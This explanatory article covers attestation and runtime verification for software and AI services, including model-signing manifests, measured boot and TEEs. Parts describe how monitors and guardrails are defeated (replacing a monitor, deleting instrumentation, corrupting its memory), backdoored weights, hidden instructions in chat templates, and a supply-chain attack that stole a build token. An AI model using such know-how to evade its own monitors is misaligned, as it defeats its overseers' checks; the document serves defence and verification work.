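# Code attestation for monitored software and AI components

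## What attestation and runtime verification each establish

Code attestation gives a remote party cryptographic evidence of which code or AI model a machine is running, so that the party can check whether it is the approved one. Runtime verification checks whether a particular run of a program follows a formal rule, while the program is running. The two belong together because the verdicts of a monitor, the program that does the checking, can be trusted only as far as the monitor itself, and attestation can provide evidence that the approved monitor is running.

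In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give examples of its use. A bank's back-end system might refuse to transact with a machine unless evidence shows that the machine is in a good state. A manufacturer might release the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only to devices that pass attestation. In such cases, the bank or manufacturer cannot inspect the machine in person, and its operator may have a reason to deceive them.

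The prover (called the attester in standards) is the machine that supplies the evidence, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Birkholz and colleagues add a "relying party", which acts on the verifier's findings, though one organisation can be both verifier and relying party. They also distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about that system. Attestation supplies evidence of trustworthiness, but somebody must still decide whether to trust the system.

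### One challenge and response

Suppose a customer wants to know whether a supplier's server runs the approved version of a small chat program. It has three files: `keys` sets up an encryption key with the other side, `send` transmits messages, and `settings` holds the configuration.

The customer needs a short fingerprint of these files, and a cryptographic hash function provides one. It turns an input of any length into a fixed-length output called a digest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function* adds two conditions for approved functions. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. Attestation needs the first condition because an attacker could otherwise write a malicious `send` with the genuine file's digest. It needs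 the second because a dishonest supplier could otherwise prepare a harmless and a harmful version with the same digest, submit the harmless one for approval and run the other.

A digest of code, configuration or data is a measurement. Say the three files have the digests 3fa1, 90c7 and 5be2 (invented, and far shorter than real ones). Hashing these together in a fixed order gives one measurement for the whole program:

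M = H(3fa1 ‖ 90c7 ‖ 5be2) = c41d

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. The customer has run the same calculation on the approved files and keeps the result, c41d, as the reference value. The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The verifier draws a fresh random number, the nonce, and sends it to the prover. Let it be 7702.
2. The prover hashes its three files and obtains M.
3. The prover computes r = H(7702 ‖ M), signs r with a private key and returns the signature.
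4. The verifier computes H(7702 ‖ c41d) from its own nonce and reference value, and uses the prover's public key to test whether the signature fits that result.

Changing one character of `send` changes M, so the test fails. It also fails if the supplier sends last week's signature, because last week's nonce was different. The verifier cannot learn from a failure which file changed. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) describes a more informative version, in which trusted hardware signs the evidence and the challenge together and the verifier compares the reported state with a set of reference values.

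The signature matters because c41d is not secret. Any machine that knows it can compute H(7702 ‖ c41d), whatever that machine is running. NIST's *digital signature* describes a scheme in which a private key signs data and a public key verifies the signature, which protects the data's authenticity and integrity but does not hide it. A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with a symmetric key, which both sides hold. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* describes it as a checksum that detects accidental and deliberate changes. Because the verifier could have made the MAC itself, the evidence will not convince a third party.

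A matching nonce shows only that the prover signed after the verifier generated the nonce, as Birkholz and colleagues explain. The signed measurement may be much older, such as one the machine took at startup, and the machine's state can change immediately after signing. If the prover instead hashed the nonce together with the full contents of the files, it would have to compute a new hash for each nonce. The verifier would then need copies of the files to repeat the calculation, because a stored digest would not be enough.

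### Why the evidence needs hardware behind it

An attacker can defeat the exchange above by replacing `send`, keeping the genuine file elsewhere on the disk, and altering the operating system so that the hashing routine reads the genuine copy. M is then c41d, the signature is valid, and the verifier accepts a machine that is running the attacker's code. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable attestation without hardware support is hopeless because a compromised operating system could produce the same evidence as an honest one. Adding more software to measure the measuring software leaves the same problem, since the added software would also have to be trusted.

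The chain must end at a root of trust, a component that the verifier assumes is trustworthy. NIST's *roots of trust* defines these as highly reliable hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and software that perform specific, critical security functions. Usually no evidence about a root of trust exists, so Birkholz and colleagues rely on another party, typically the manufacturer, to vouch for it. *SoK*, a survey of defences for running programs by Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), distinguishes the jobs of measuring the software, storing the secret keys and signing the reports, and one chip need not do all three.

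A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small piece of hardware, once a separate chip and now often part of the processor, that stores measurements and signs them. It does not read the files itself. Birkholz and colleagues point out that another component has to supply the measurements, so a TPM can put a genuine signature on a false measurement if that component is corrupt.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a physical device that safeguards cryptographic keys and computes with them, as NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines it. A TPM does many of the same things, but Microsoft's *The Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* stresses its close link to the boot process, in which a machine with a TPM measures and logs the software that starts on it. A signature from an ordinary HSM shows that somebody had access to the key, but does not by itself show which software requested the signature.

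A trusted execution environment (TEE) goes further and protects the running program. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as an environment that provides assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data in use inside it, or alter the code executing there. Unauthorised parties can include the host's operating system, its administrators and the owner of the machine. The definition does not require attestability, which the Consortium lists as an optional feature. A vendor who says only that a service "runs in a TEE" has therefore not promised evidence that a customer can check.

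The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the evidence to be true. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. For the chat program on a machine with a TPM, the TCB includes the chip, the start-up firmware and the operating system that reads the files. Moving the program into a TEE can remove the host's operating system from the TCB, but the evidence then depends on the processor maker's isolation.

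### Checking a run against a specification

None of this shows the customer what the chat program does once it is running. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study and use of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. The paper contrasts it with model checking, which examines every possible run of a model of the system. Runtime verification examines a run that the real system produces. Because it needs no model, it works on a program whose internals are hidden, but it establishes nothing about runs that nobody observed.

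Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, divide the work into three steps: write a specification, generate a monitor from it, and connect the monitor to the system. Take the rule that the chat program sends no message before the key exchange ends. Three events are enough to express it: `start` when the exchange begins, `key_done` when it ends, and `send` when a message goes out. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, the specification is

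¬send U key_done

which reads "no send until key_done". The sequence of events so far is the trace, and the monitor reads it and gives a verdict. Leucker and Schallhart use three verdicts. The verdict is *true* if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the specification, *false* if no continuation does, and *inconclusive* otherwise.

| Trace so far | Verdict |
|---|---|
| start | inconclusive |
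| start, key_done | true |
| start, key_done, send | true |
| start, send | false |
| start, send, key_done | false |

Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading, because in the first row it would have to report the rule as kept or broken before either is established.

A verdict of true or false is final. If the program later starts a second key exchange and sends a message in the middle of it, this monitor still returns true, since the specification covered only the first exchange. A stricter specification would require that whenever an exchange starts, no message goes out until it ends. The monitor for that rule can never return true, because a later exchange might always break it, so its best possible verdict is inconclusive. When a vendor reports that its monitor found no problems, this often means "no violation so far".

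Instrumentation extracts the events from the running system and passes them to the monitor. In the chat program, a developer could add a line to the sending function that reports `send` each time it runs. *Interactive Runtime Verification* (2017) uses a debugger instead, with breakpoints and watchpoints that generate an event when the program calls a function or accesses a variable. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) arranges the methods on a spectrum from completely synchronous to completely asynchronous. If the program waits for the monitor at each event, the monitor can catch a premature message before it is sent. Not waiting slows the program less, but the message may already be gone when the verdict arrives. Leucker and Schallhart also allow for offline monitoring, where the monitor reads a recorded trace afterwards.

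Instrumentation inside the program is itself code, so adding a reporting line to `send` changes the digest of the file that contains `send`. The reference value must therefore be computed from the instrumented version.

### Known code and checked behaviour

The table shows what a customer can conclude, depending on whether they know the code and whether someone has checked the behaviour, assuming the hardware is sound.

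| | Behaviour unchecked | Behaviour checked |
|---|---|---|
| **Code unknown** | Nothing beyond the supplier's word | The reported trace kept the specification, if the monitor and the events were genuine |
| **Code known** | The measured files were the approved ones; what they did is open | The approved program kept the specification in this run, if the attestation also covered the monitor and its instrumentation |

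Code that matches its approved measurement can still misbehave. The `keys` file may have contained a bug when it was approved, in which case a matching measurement means the bug is still there. An attacker may also misuse code without modifying it. Ammar and colleagues describe code-reuse attacks, which exploit a memory error to make a program execute fragments of its own instructions in an unintended order. In a data-only attack, the attacker just overwrites a variable. If the chat program keeps a flag for "key exchange finished", an attacker who flips it makes the program send a message before the exchange is finished. The program's own code allows that path, and every file still hashes to its approved digest.

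Running the program inside a TEE does not fix this. Thomas and colleagues note that Linux in a protected virtual machine is just as vulnerable to attacks through its input data as Linux running natively. Control-flow attestation addresses part of the problem by supplying signed evidence of the path a program took. In this example, a monitor would also detect the attack, because it would receive `start, send` and return false.

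Runtime verification has a different weakness, because its verdict depends on an intact monitor and an accurate record of events. If the supplier deletes the reporting line from `send`, the program performs `start, send, key_done`, but the monitor receives only `start, key_done` and returns true. The supplier could also replace the monitor with a program that always prints "true", or edit the log that an offline monitor reads. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023), whose prototype monitor runs outside the TEE, treats the monitor as a likely target. Measuring the program would expose the deleted line, and measuring the monitor would expose the replacement.

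Using both techniques closes these gaps but leaves others. An attacker who corrupts the monitor's memory while it runs can stop it from reporting violations without changing its files, so the measurements still match and the verdict looks clean. Also, a genuine monitor checks only what the specification covers. The rule about key exchange, for example, would not stop the chat program from sending properly encrypted messages to the wrong person.

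Attestation for a monitored service must start with setting reference values, because a measurement means little without something to compare it to. The next steps are to measure the code, then attest its execution and the monitor that watches it. An AI service also requires attesting the model and its guardrail, a monitor that checks or blocks the model's inputs, outputs or tool calls. The verifier must then check the evidence and judge how far to rely on the hardware that signed it.

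## Fixing what the code and the model should be

In the chat-program example, the customer hashed the approved files and kept the result, c41d, as the reference value. The example assumed that the customer had the files and a reason to approve them. More often, a supplier writes the source code, a build service turns it into a package, and the customer downloads the package without seeing either step. If the customer hashes that package, the reference value will match any server running it, even if an attacker tampered with the package before the customer downloaded it.

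The customer needs evidence that a digest belongs to code somebody has reviewed. For software, this evidence can come from rebuilding the package or from signed records of how the supplier built it. Such evidence is harder to get for models because rebuilding one is expensive, and a working model needs several files besides its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

### Tracing a package to its source

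A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and settings always give the same output, bit for bit. Many builds are not, because the tools write the current time or a folder name into the package, or pack the files in whatever order the disk returns them. None of this affects what the program does, but each difference changes the digest. Developers remove these differences by setting a constant timestamp, sorting the files and pinning the exact version of every tool and dependency, including the tool that inserts a monitor's instrumentation. For Java programs, a verifier can also normalise the bytecode before hashing it.

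With a reproducible build, the customer or an independent rebuilder can compile the reviewed source and compare the output's digest with that of the supplier's package. A match shows that the package came from that source. The source may still be malicious, and the comparison will miss a corrupt compiler or dependency if both builds used it.

A customer who cannot rebuild a package can check its provenance, a signed record of who built it, how, and from what source. in-toto is a framework for such records. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that each party in the supply chain logs the steps it performed, and that an in-toto statement lists the digests of the files involved.

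SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification with levels for how far a customer can rely on a build. At Build Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and signs the provenance. Build Level 3 adds isolation. Under the rules in SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), one build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, influence a later build's environment, or reach the platform's secrets, such as its signing key. Level 3 therefore lets the customer trust the platform instead of having to trust every developer who can influence the build, as at Level 2.

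If these records are signed with a long-lived private key, attackers can steal the key. Sigstore, a free signing service, uses temporary keys instead. The developer or build job logs in with an existing account through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a common protocol for proving an identity online. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account, and the signer uses the key once and discards it. Sigstore also enters the signature in a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. If verifiers accept only logged signatures, a supplier cannot secretly sign a special version for one customer. Developers can also watch the log for signatures they did not make.

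| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | The package came from this source | Whether the source, compiler and dependencies are safe |
| Provenance | Which platform built the package, and from which source | Whether malicious code interfered during the build |
| Sigstore signature | Which account signed these exact bytes | Whether an attacker was using the account |
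| Transparency log | The signature is on public record | Whether anybody is watching, and whether the signed file is safe |

### A malicious release with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, on the npm package registry. All 84 versions carried valid provenance. TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) gives the sequence of events (times in UTC).

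1. At about 10:49, the attacker proposed a code change from a copy of the project. TanStack had an automatic job on GitHub that measured the size of proposed changes, and this job ran the outsider's code without waiting for approval.
2. The code put malicious files in a cache of dependencies, under the name that TanStack's release job would later look up. GitHub saved the cache at 11:29. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it.
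3. At 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job restored the poisoned cache and ran the malicious files.
4. Those files searched the memory of the build process for its OIDC token, the credential that identified the job to npm, and used it to publish directly. The publications arrived between 19:20 and 19:26.

The malware stole cloud credentials and SSH keys from machines that installed it. It also republished other packages the victim maintained with the malware inside. Borecraft (2026) lists `guardrails-ai`, a Python library for building guardrails, among the affected packages.

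The package would have passed a signature check. It would also have passed a check for the expected builder, repository and workflow, as SLSA concedes, because the provenance listed all three correctly. The attacker had run code inside the genuine pipeline, so did not need to forge anything. If a customer had taken a reference value from npm that evening and then attested a server running the package, the measurement would have matched. The customer would have had good evidence that the server was running the published package, but would not have known that the package was malware.

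Another check, a rule against packages from failed jobs, would have flagged all 84 versions, because both release jobs failed. SLSA estimates that such monitoring would have detected the attack within minutes, though standard provenance tools do not check the job's outcome. The rule would have worked partly by luck, since the jobs failed because the malware broke TanStack's tests. Linsley notes that a more careful attacker could have published unnoticed for hours longer.

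An independent rebuild is the better check, because a clean machine would not have used the poisoned cache. Even if TanStack's builds were not bit-for-bit reproducible, comparing the rebuilt package with the published one would have revealed `router_init.js`, a 2.3 MB file that the attacker had added.

News reports said the packages had Build Level 3 provenance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, for example, repeated this description from the security company StepSecurity. The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the attack. The project has an interest in saying so, but its rules do explicitly forbid this kind of cache poisoning. A customer who had insisted on Level 3 would have been safe, but would also have rejected TanStack's legitimate releases if they had only npm's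 built-in provenance. GitHub has since closed the route the attacker used to write to the cache, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* (2026).

Checking provenance does stop simpler attacks. Somebody used a stolen token to upload malicious versions of Axios, another JavaScript library. Those versions had no provenance, whereas legitimate releases came through a verified pipeline. AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* points out that a provenance check would have caught the malicious versions.

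Few customers can run all these checks on every dependency. With SLSA's Verification Summary Attestation, a trusted verifier examines the records for them and publishes one signed result. This saves customers work but makes them depend on the verifier's policy. A verifier that checked only for valid signatures and expected builders would have approved the TanStack malware.

### What a model's manifest has to cover

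Retraining a model can't confirm its digest the way a clean rebuild can for software. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that two models trained on different types of GPU, the processors that run most AI models, can learn different weights even with the same data order and random seed. Their digests then differ, so the reference value has to come from whoever produced the model, which makes the signature and records behind that value more important.

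OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, has a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The signer's tool hashes every file in the model's folder and writes the results into a manifest. With invented digests, a small one might contain:

```
model-00001.safetensors    8d20
model-00002.safetensors    e61b
config.json                41fe
tokenizer.json             c7a3
chat_template.jinja        09b5
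```

The tool then signs the manifest, so a single signature covers all the files. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the manifest is an in-toto statement, an envelope holds the statement and its signature, and a Sigstore bundle holds the envelope. The bundle also contains the certificate or key needed to check the signature. It is a separate file stored beside the model, so signing does not alter the model.

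To check a model, the customer hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and verifies the signature. The customer must also check who signed, because anyone with a suitable account can get a valid Sigstore signature. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the signer's expected identity and login provider.

Publishers can use ordinary keys and certificates instead. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue and tells customers to download the certificate from the catalogue's own server. Keeping a copy of that certificate and comparing it on later downloads would be prudent, because otherwise somebody who took over the server could replace the model, signature and certificate together undetected.

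The signature protects only the files that the signer chooses to include in the manifest. The table lists the minimum set of files for a language model and gives an example of what can go wrong if one is left out.

| File | What it does | If the manifest omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned | An attacker can substitute a model with a backdoor, which behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input |
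| Tokenizer | Converts text to the numbers the model reads, and back | Swapping two entries makes the approved weights read or write one word as another |
| Configuration | Sets the model's structure and how the software runs it | A changed setting can cut answers short or degrade them on long inputs |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions and messages into one text | An attacker can insert a hidden instruction into every conversation |
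| Adapters | Add small sets of weights to a base model | A file of a few megabytes can change the model's behaviour while the base model's digest still matches |
| Loading code | Reads the files and builds the model in memory | A script can change the weights after the hash, or copy users' prompts elsewhere |

The chat template is a small program that runs on every request, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like formatting. A customer who attests only the weights could receive answers steered by an instruction in the template that neither the customer nor the model's publisher wrote.

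Even if the manifest is complete, the verifier should reject any file not listed in it. Some loading software picks up an adapter or script just because it is in the folder.

### Quantized and fine-tuned versions

A supplier may serve a different version of a model from the one it approved. Quantization, for example, stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 35 GB at 4 bits. The two versions have unrelated digests, although one was made directly from the other. Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, also changes the digest.

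Each version therefore needs its own manifest and reference value. The customer also needs a record linking it to its parent, because the digest 35f0 on its own gives no hint whether the file is a compressed copy of the approved model or something else entirely. Such a record might contain:

```
parent      b8c2   (approved model, 16-bit)
tool        6e19   (quantization program)
settings    d403
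output      35f0   (4-bit model)
```

If the party that ran the tool signs this record, a verifier can start from 35f0 and follow the link to b8c2. For an adapter, the record should name both the base model and the adapter, because the same adapter may behave differently on another base. The signed record does not show that the 4-bit model behaves like its 16-bit parent, so someone who evaluated the 16-bit version for safety has to test the 4-bit version as well.

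*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework from Intel Labs, extends such records to a model's whole lifecycle. It requires a signed record for every transformation of the model, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. Companies that run these steps install an attestation client. A transparency service generates, stores and distributes the records, along with "golden values", the reference values for the model and its parts. Verifiers state in advance which operators and steps they expect, so they can detect a step that is missing, out of order or performed by an unexpected operator.

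Ordinary tools for tracking machine-learning experiments record much of the same information, but Spoczynski and colleagues point out that these tools typically don't authenticate it. Atlas assumes that the computing provider, the site that hosts the model, and even the model's producer may be dishonest. For instance, a provider might skip part of the training to save money, or a producer might misstate which model it started from. A signature alone would not help, since a dishonest party can sign a false record. Atlas therefore runs steps inside TEEs, so that the hardware can attest to which software processed the model. The same approach can attest a quantization step.

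The Atlas prototype covers two fine-tuning jobs, one on BERT, an early language model, and one on bge-reranker, which ranks search results. Both models are far smaller than today's large language models. Atlas also assumes that the transparency service and the verifiers are honest, and it does not address physical or side-channel attacks on the hardware. A customer relying on Atlas would want to know who runs the transparency service, especially if the model's vendor does.

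### Merkle trees and the time to hash a model

A program of a few megabytes takes a fraction of a second to hash, but a large model takes long enough that operators may be tempted to skip the check. In standard hash functions such as SHA-256, each step depends on the one before, so extra processors do not speed up the hashing of a single file.

A Merkle tree removes this dependency by hashing pieces separately and then combining the digests in pairs. Take a 140 GB model in four shards of 35 GB, S₁ to S₄:

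h₁ = H(S₁), h₂ = H(S₂), h₃ = H(S₃), h₄ = H(S₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The root is the reference value for all the weights. Four processors can compute h₁ to h₄ at the same time, and combining them takes almost no time because each digest is a few dozen bytes long.

Suppose one processor hashes 2 GB per second. Hashing the whole model takes 140 ÷ 2 = 70 seconds. If the publisher changes only S₃, it must recompute h₃, h₃₄ and the root but can reuse h₁, h₂ and h₁₂. The recomputation takes 35 ÷ 2 = 17.5 seconds. With 32 shards of 4.375 GB each, rehashing one changed shard would take about 2.2 seconds.

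A plain list of file digests, as in OMS, gives the same saving when one file changes, but the tree also allows short proofs. To show that one of 32 shards belongs to the model, the prover supplies that shard and five digests, one for each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the root without the other 31 shards. Transparency logs use the same construction for proofs that an entry is in the log.

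Old digests can be reused only if their shards have not changed. A publisher that has just edited S₃ knows that the other shards are the same. But a server that has to prove it holds the approved model must hash all 140 GB again unless something has protected the shards since the last check, because an attacker could have changed any of them. Quantization and full fine-tuning usually change every shard, which leaves no digests to reuse.

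The root also depends on the size and order of the pieces and on the hash function. Two honest parties that split the same model differently will get different roots, so the reference value has to come with these settings.

### Hashing on the GPU

The assumed 2 GB per second is realistic for an ordinary processor (CPU), though published figures vary. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. Gan and Ghodsi report a slower case, where hashing the 8.6 GB model GPT2-XL took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, a 140 GB model would take about seven minutes.

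A GPU's thousands of small processing units suit a Merkle tree well. In Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's system for NVIDIA GPUs, each thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes, and further threads combine the digests in pairs. The weights are already in GPU memory, but in separate pieces. Copying them into one continuous block first would have doubled the memory needed for GPT2-XL. Sentry can instead hash the pieces where they are, using a table of their addresses and 54 MB of extra memory.

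On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, this method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as a CPU running the same hash function. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3. Gains with SHA-256 were smaller, up to about 30 times on the A6000 and 52 times on an A100, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The method gave identical digests on all four GPU types tested, which is necessary for a reference value from one machine to work on another. However, the largest model tested was GPT2-XL, and a 140 GB model would not fit in the memory of a single A6000.

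Sentry can also produce a digest for each layer. If fine-tuning changes only some layers, a verifier can use these digests to confirm that the others still match the parent model. Hashing time depends on the number of layers as well as the model's size. ResNet152, an image model with 932 layers, took longer to hash this way than a model 2.4 times as large with 38 layers.

Sentry protects an honest user against a tampered download. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine doing the hashing is secure. Their hashing speeds therefore do not help a customer who distrusts the supplier's server, because that server could return the expected digest without hashing anything.

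Spoczynski and Melara propose a design for Intel GPUs to address this problem. It would hash the model on the GPU that runs it, inside a protected area shared with a confidential virtual machine (an entire virtual machine running inside a TEE). They divide the design's features as follows.

| Available now | Awaiting Intel TDX Connect |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 and SHA-384 hashing on the GPU | Hardware attestation of the result |
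| Integration with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library | Verification that the host cannot tamper with |

TDX is Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, and TDX Connect is an extension that would give them a secure channel to a GPU. Until TDX Connect is in place, the design offers faster hashing but no hardware evidence that the hashing happened.

Much of the working code hashes several models at once to save time. One version processes two in parallel, and others handle batches of 8 to 64 models or more. For a model too large for GPU memory, the design loads one chunk at a time, hashes it and frees the memory, then builds a Merkle tree from the chunk hashes.

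How fast this runs is unknown. Spoczynski and Melara write that GPU hashing cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and elsewhere that it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but the "Performance Results" section of their paper is empty. The figure of "minutes" is also doubtful, because their own estimate for 10,000 models implies 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB on a CPU. The millisecond figure could apply only to weights already on the GPU, because they give the speed of the link between main memory and the GPU as 32 GB per second, and moving 140 GB across it would take more than four seconds before any hashing.

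Their published PyTorch code has two further problems. First, it hashes the model file and then reads it from disk again to load it, which leaves a time-of-check gap in which somebody could replace the file. Second, unless the user supplies the signers' keys, the code marks any file as verified without comparing its digest with anything. A team using this code should load the same bytes that it hashed, and should either supply the keys or compare the digest with a reference value. Even then, an attacker with access to the server's memory could change the weights after loading.

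## Measuring code at start-up and while it runs

A reference value helps only if the supplier's server measures the code it actually runs. Surminski, Niesler and colleagues (2023) distinguish three ways to get a trustworthy measurement from an untrusted machine. Hardware-based methods use a trusted subsystem inside the machine, software-based methods work without one, and hybrid methods protect the measuring software with small hardware additions. Which method to use usually depends on the machine.

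| Machine | Method | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Server, PC or cloud virtual machine | Hardware-based | A TPM or TEE |
| Small device whose chip the maker can still choose | Hybrid | A few extra circuits and a program in read-only memory |
| Device already in the field, with neither | Software-only | Exact knowledge of the device's speed and its connection |

### Measured boot

In measured boot, each stage of the start-up hashes the next stage before running it. The firmware hashes the boot loader, the boot loader hashes the kernel (the core of the operating system), and so on. Each stage sends its digest to the TPM, which keeps the results in registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them, by this rule:

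new register = H(old register ‖ measurement)

Suppose the server for the chat program starts in three stages, with invented digests of 2b90 for the boot loader, 7e15 for the kernel and 64af for the initial file system. The register starts at zero.

R₁ = H(0000 ‖ 2b90) = 8c3e

R₂ = H(8c3e ‖ 7e15) = 05d7

R₃ = H(05d7 ‖ 64af) = b912

The stages also write their measurements to a log, which any privileged program can edit. The server sends the log to the verifier along with the TPM's signature over the nonce and b912. The verifier then replays the log.

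1. It checks the signature and the nonce.
2. It starts from 0000 and applies the extend rule to each log entry in order.
3. It compares the result with the signed register. If they differ, the log is false or incomplete.
4. It compares each log entry with the reference value for that stage.

Suppose an attacker installs a malicious kernel with the digest f00a. The boot loader measures it before it runs, so R₂ becomes H(8c3e ‖ f00a) = 41c6, and R₃ becomes H(41c6 ‖ 64af) = 9d08. Once running, the kernel can change its log entry back to 7e15. The verifier's replay then gives b912, but the TPM signed 9d08. To make the register match the altered log, the kernel would have to find a measurement that takes the register from 9d08 to b912, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. Only a restart resets the register to zero, and the boot loader would then measure the malicious kernel again.

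The verifier can also see from the log which stage changed. The single digest in the chat-program example did not show this. Measured boot does not stop the malicious kernel from starting. A server can run secure boot alongside it, which blocks code without an approved signature but leaves no evidence for a remote party.

All of this depends on a sound hash function. In *Pioneer* (2005), Seshadri, Luk and colleagues pointed out that TPMs then relied on SHA-1, and that researchers had just broken its resistance to collisions, where two inputs have the same digest. The only remedy was to replace the chip. Current TPMs support several hash functions, so a verifier should ask for the SHA-256 registers and reject SHA-1.

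### Files that load after the boot

The boot stages measure only what the server needs to start. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues measuring after that. Before the kernel runs a program or loads a library that IMA's policy covers, IMA hashes the file, adds an entry to its own log and extends register 10 of the TPM. The verifier replays this log in the same way.

Programs start in a slightly different order each time, so register 10 rarely ends with the same value twice, even on an uncompromised machine. The verifier therefore has to check each entry individually, which requires a reference value for every file that might appear. On a general-purpose server this can mean thousands of files, some of which change with each software update, so IMA works best on a machine that does one job.

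The policy must be written carefully for AI services because much of their code is in Python. The kernel treats the Python interpreter as the program and a script as a file that the interpreter reads. A policy that measures only executables and libraries would record the approved interpreter and miss a malicious script.

In *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues experimented with combining measured boot and IMA on a Linux system that rewrites and filters messages before passing them from a high-security network to a lower-security one. The boot loader's digest went into TPM register 4, its command line into 8, the initial file system into 9, and the security policies, including IMA's own, into 11. The TPM then locked the attestation program's signing key to those four registers. If any of them held the wrong value, the program could not sign, so a valid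 signature was evidence of a good boot. The researchers did not lock the key to register 10 because they considered it unsuitable.

Thomas and colleagues also measured the system again while it ran. They started with the kernel, because a corrupt kernel could falsify every later hash, then measured the access-control policy, the configuration files and finally the message-handling programs. They found the move from boot to run time "messy" because no single moment separates the two. They tested attacks on both the configuration and the executables of the kernel and IMA, but only on the configuration of the boot loader and the tool that measured the kernel. The results therefore give little evidence of how the system would handle an attacker who replaced either of those last two programs.

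### What a TEE measures at launch

A TEE does its first measurement in the processor or in the cloud provider's trusted hardware, without relying on the host's firmware or boot loader. With Intel TDX, a trusted Intel module hashes the virtual machine's initial memory as the host loads it and stores the result in a register called MRTD, which nobody can change after launch. Four other registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero and follow the extend rule. AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines split off from a customer's cloud server, use numbered registers called PCRs. The table lists their usual contents.

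| Register | What it covers |
|---|---|
| TDX MRTD | Initial memory, usually just the virtual firmware |
| TDX RTMR0 | Firmware configuration |
| TDX RTMR1 | Boot loader and kernel |
| TDX RTMR2 | Kernel command line and initial file system |
| TDX RTMR3 | Left for the application to use |
| Nitro PCR0 | The whole enclave image |
| Nitro PCR1 | Kernel and start-up files |
| Nitro PCR2 | The application |
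| Nitro PCR3 | The access role of the parent server |
| Nitro PCR4 | The identity of the parent server |
| Nitro PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image |

If MRTD covers only the firmware, a verifier that checks nothing else can't tell an approved virtual machine from a malicious one that has the same firmware but a different kernel. The difference would appear in RTMR1, so the verifier also has to replay the log for that register. If the chat program is on a disk that the virtual machine mounts later, the first three runtime registers may not cover it, so the supplier would have to extend RTMR3 with the program's digest before starting the program.

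Nitro is simpler to check because the application is inside the image. The build tool prints PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, so a customer who can reproduce the build gets the reference values directly. That is a good reason to choose Nitro for a small service that rarely changes, such as a monitor. TDX suits a larger system that needs an ordinary operating system and disks, but it involves more logs and more reference values.

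### Timing a checksum with SWATT

Many small devices have neither a TPM nor a TEE. A factory controller may have a few kilobytes of memory and nowhere to store a key that its own software can't read, so malware could read any key and use it to sign anything. Software-only attestation measures time instead of relying on keys. SWATT, from 2004, is the best-known early scheme.

1. The verifier sends the device a random challenge.
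2. The device uses the challenge as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, which produces a sequence of memory addresses.
3. The device reads each address in turn and mixes its contents into a running checksum.
4. After a set number of reads, it returns the checksum.
5. The verifier, which has a copy of the correct memory, computes the same checksum. It accepts the answer if the checksums match and the answer arrived before a deadline.

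Malware can keep a copy of the bytes it overwrote and supply them whenever the checksum reads an altered address. But the checksum reads addresses in an unpredictable order, so the malware has to test every one. The extra instructions slow down every read, and the checksum misses its deadline.

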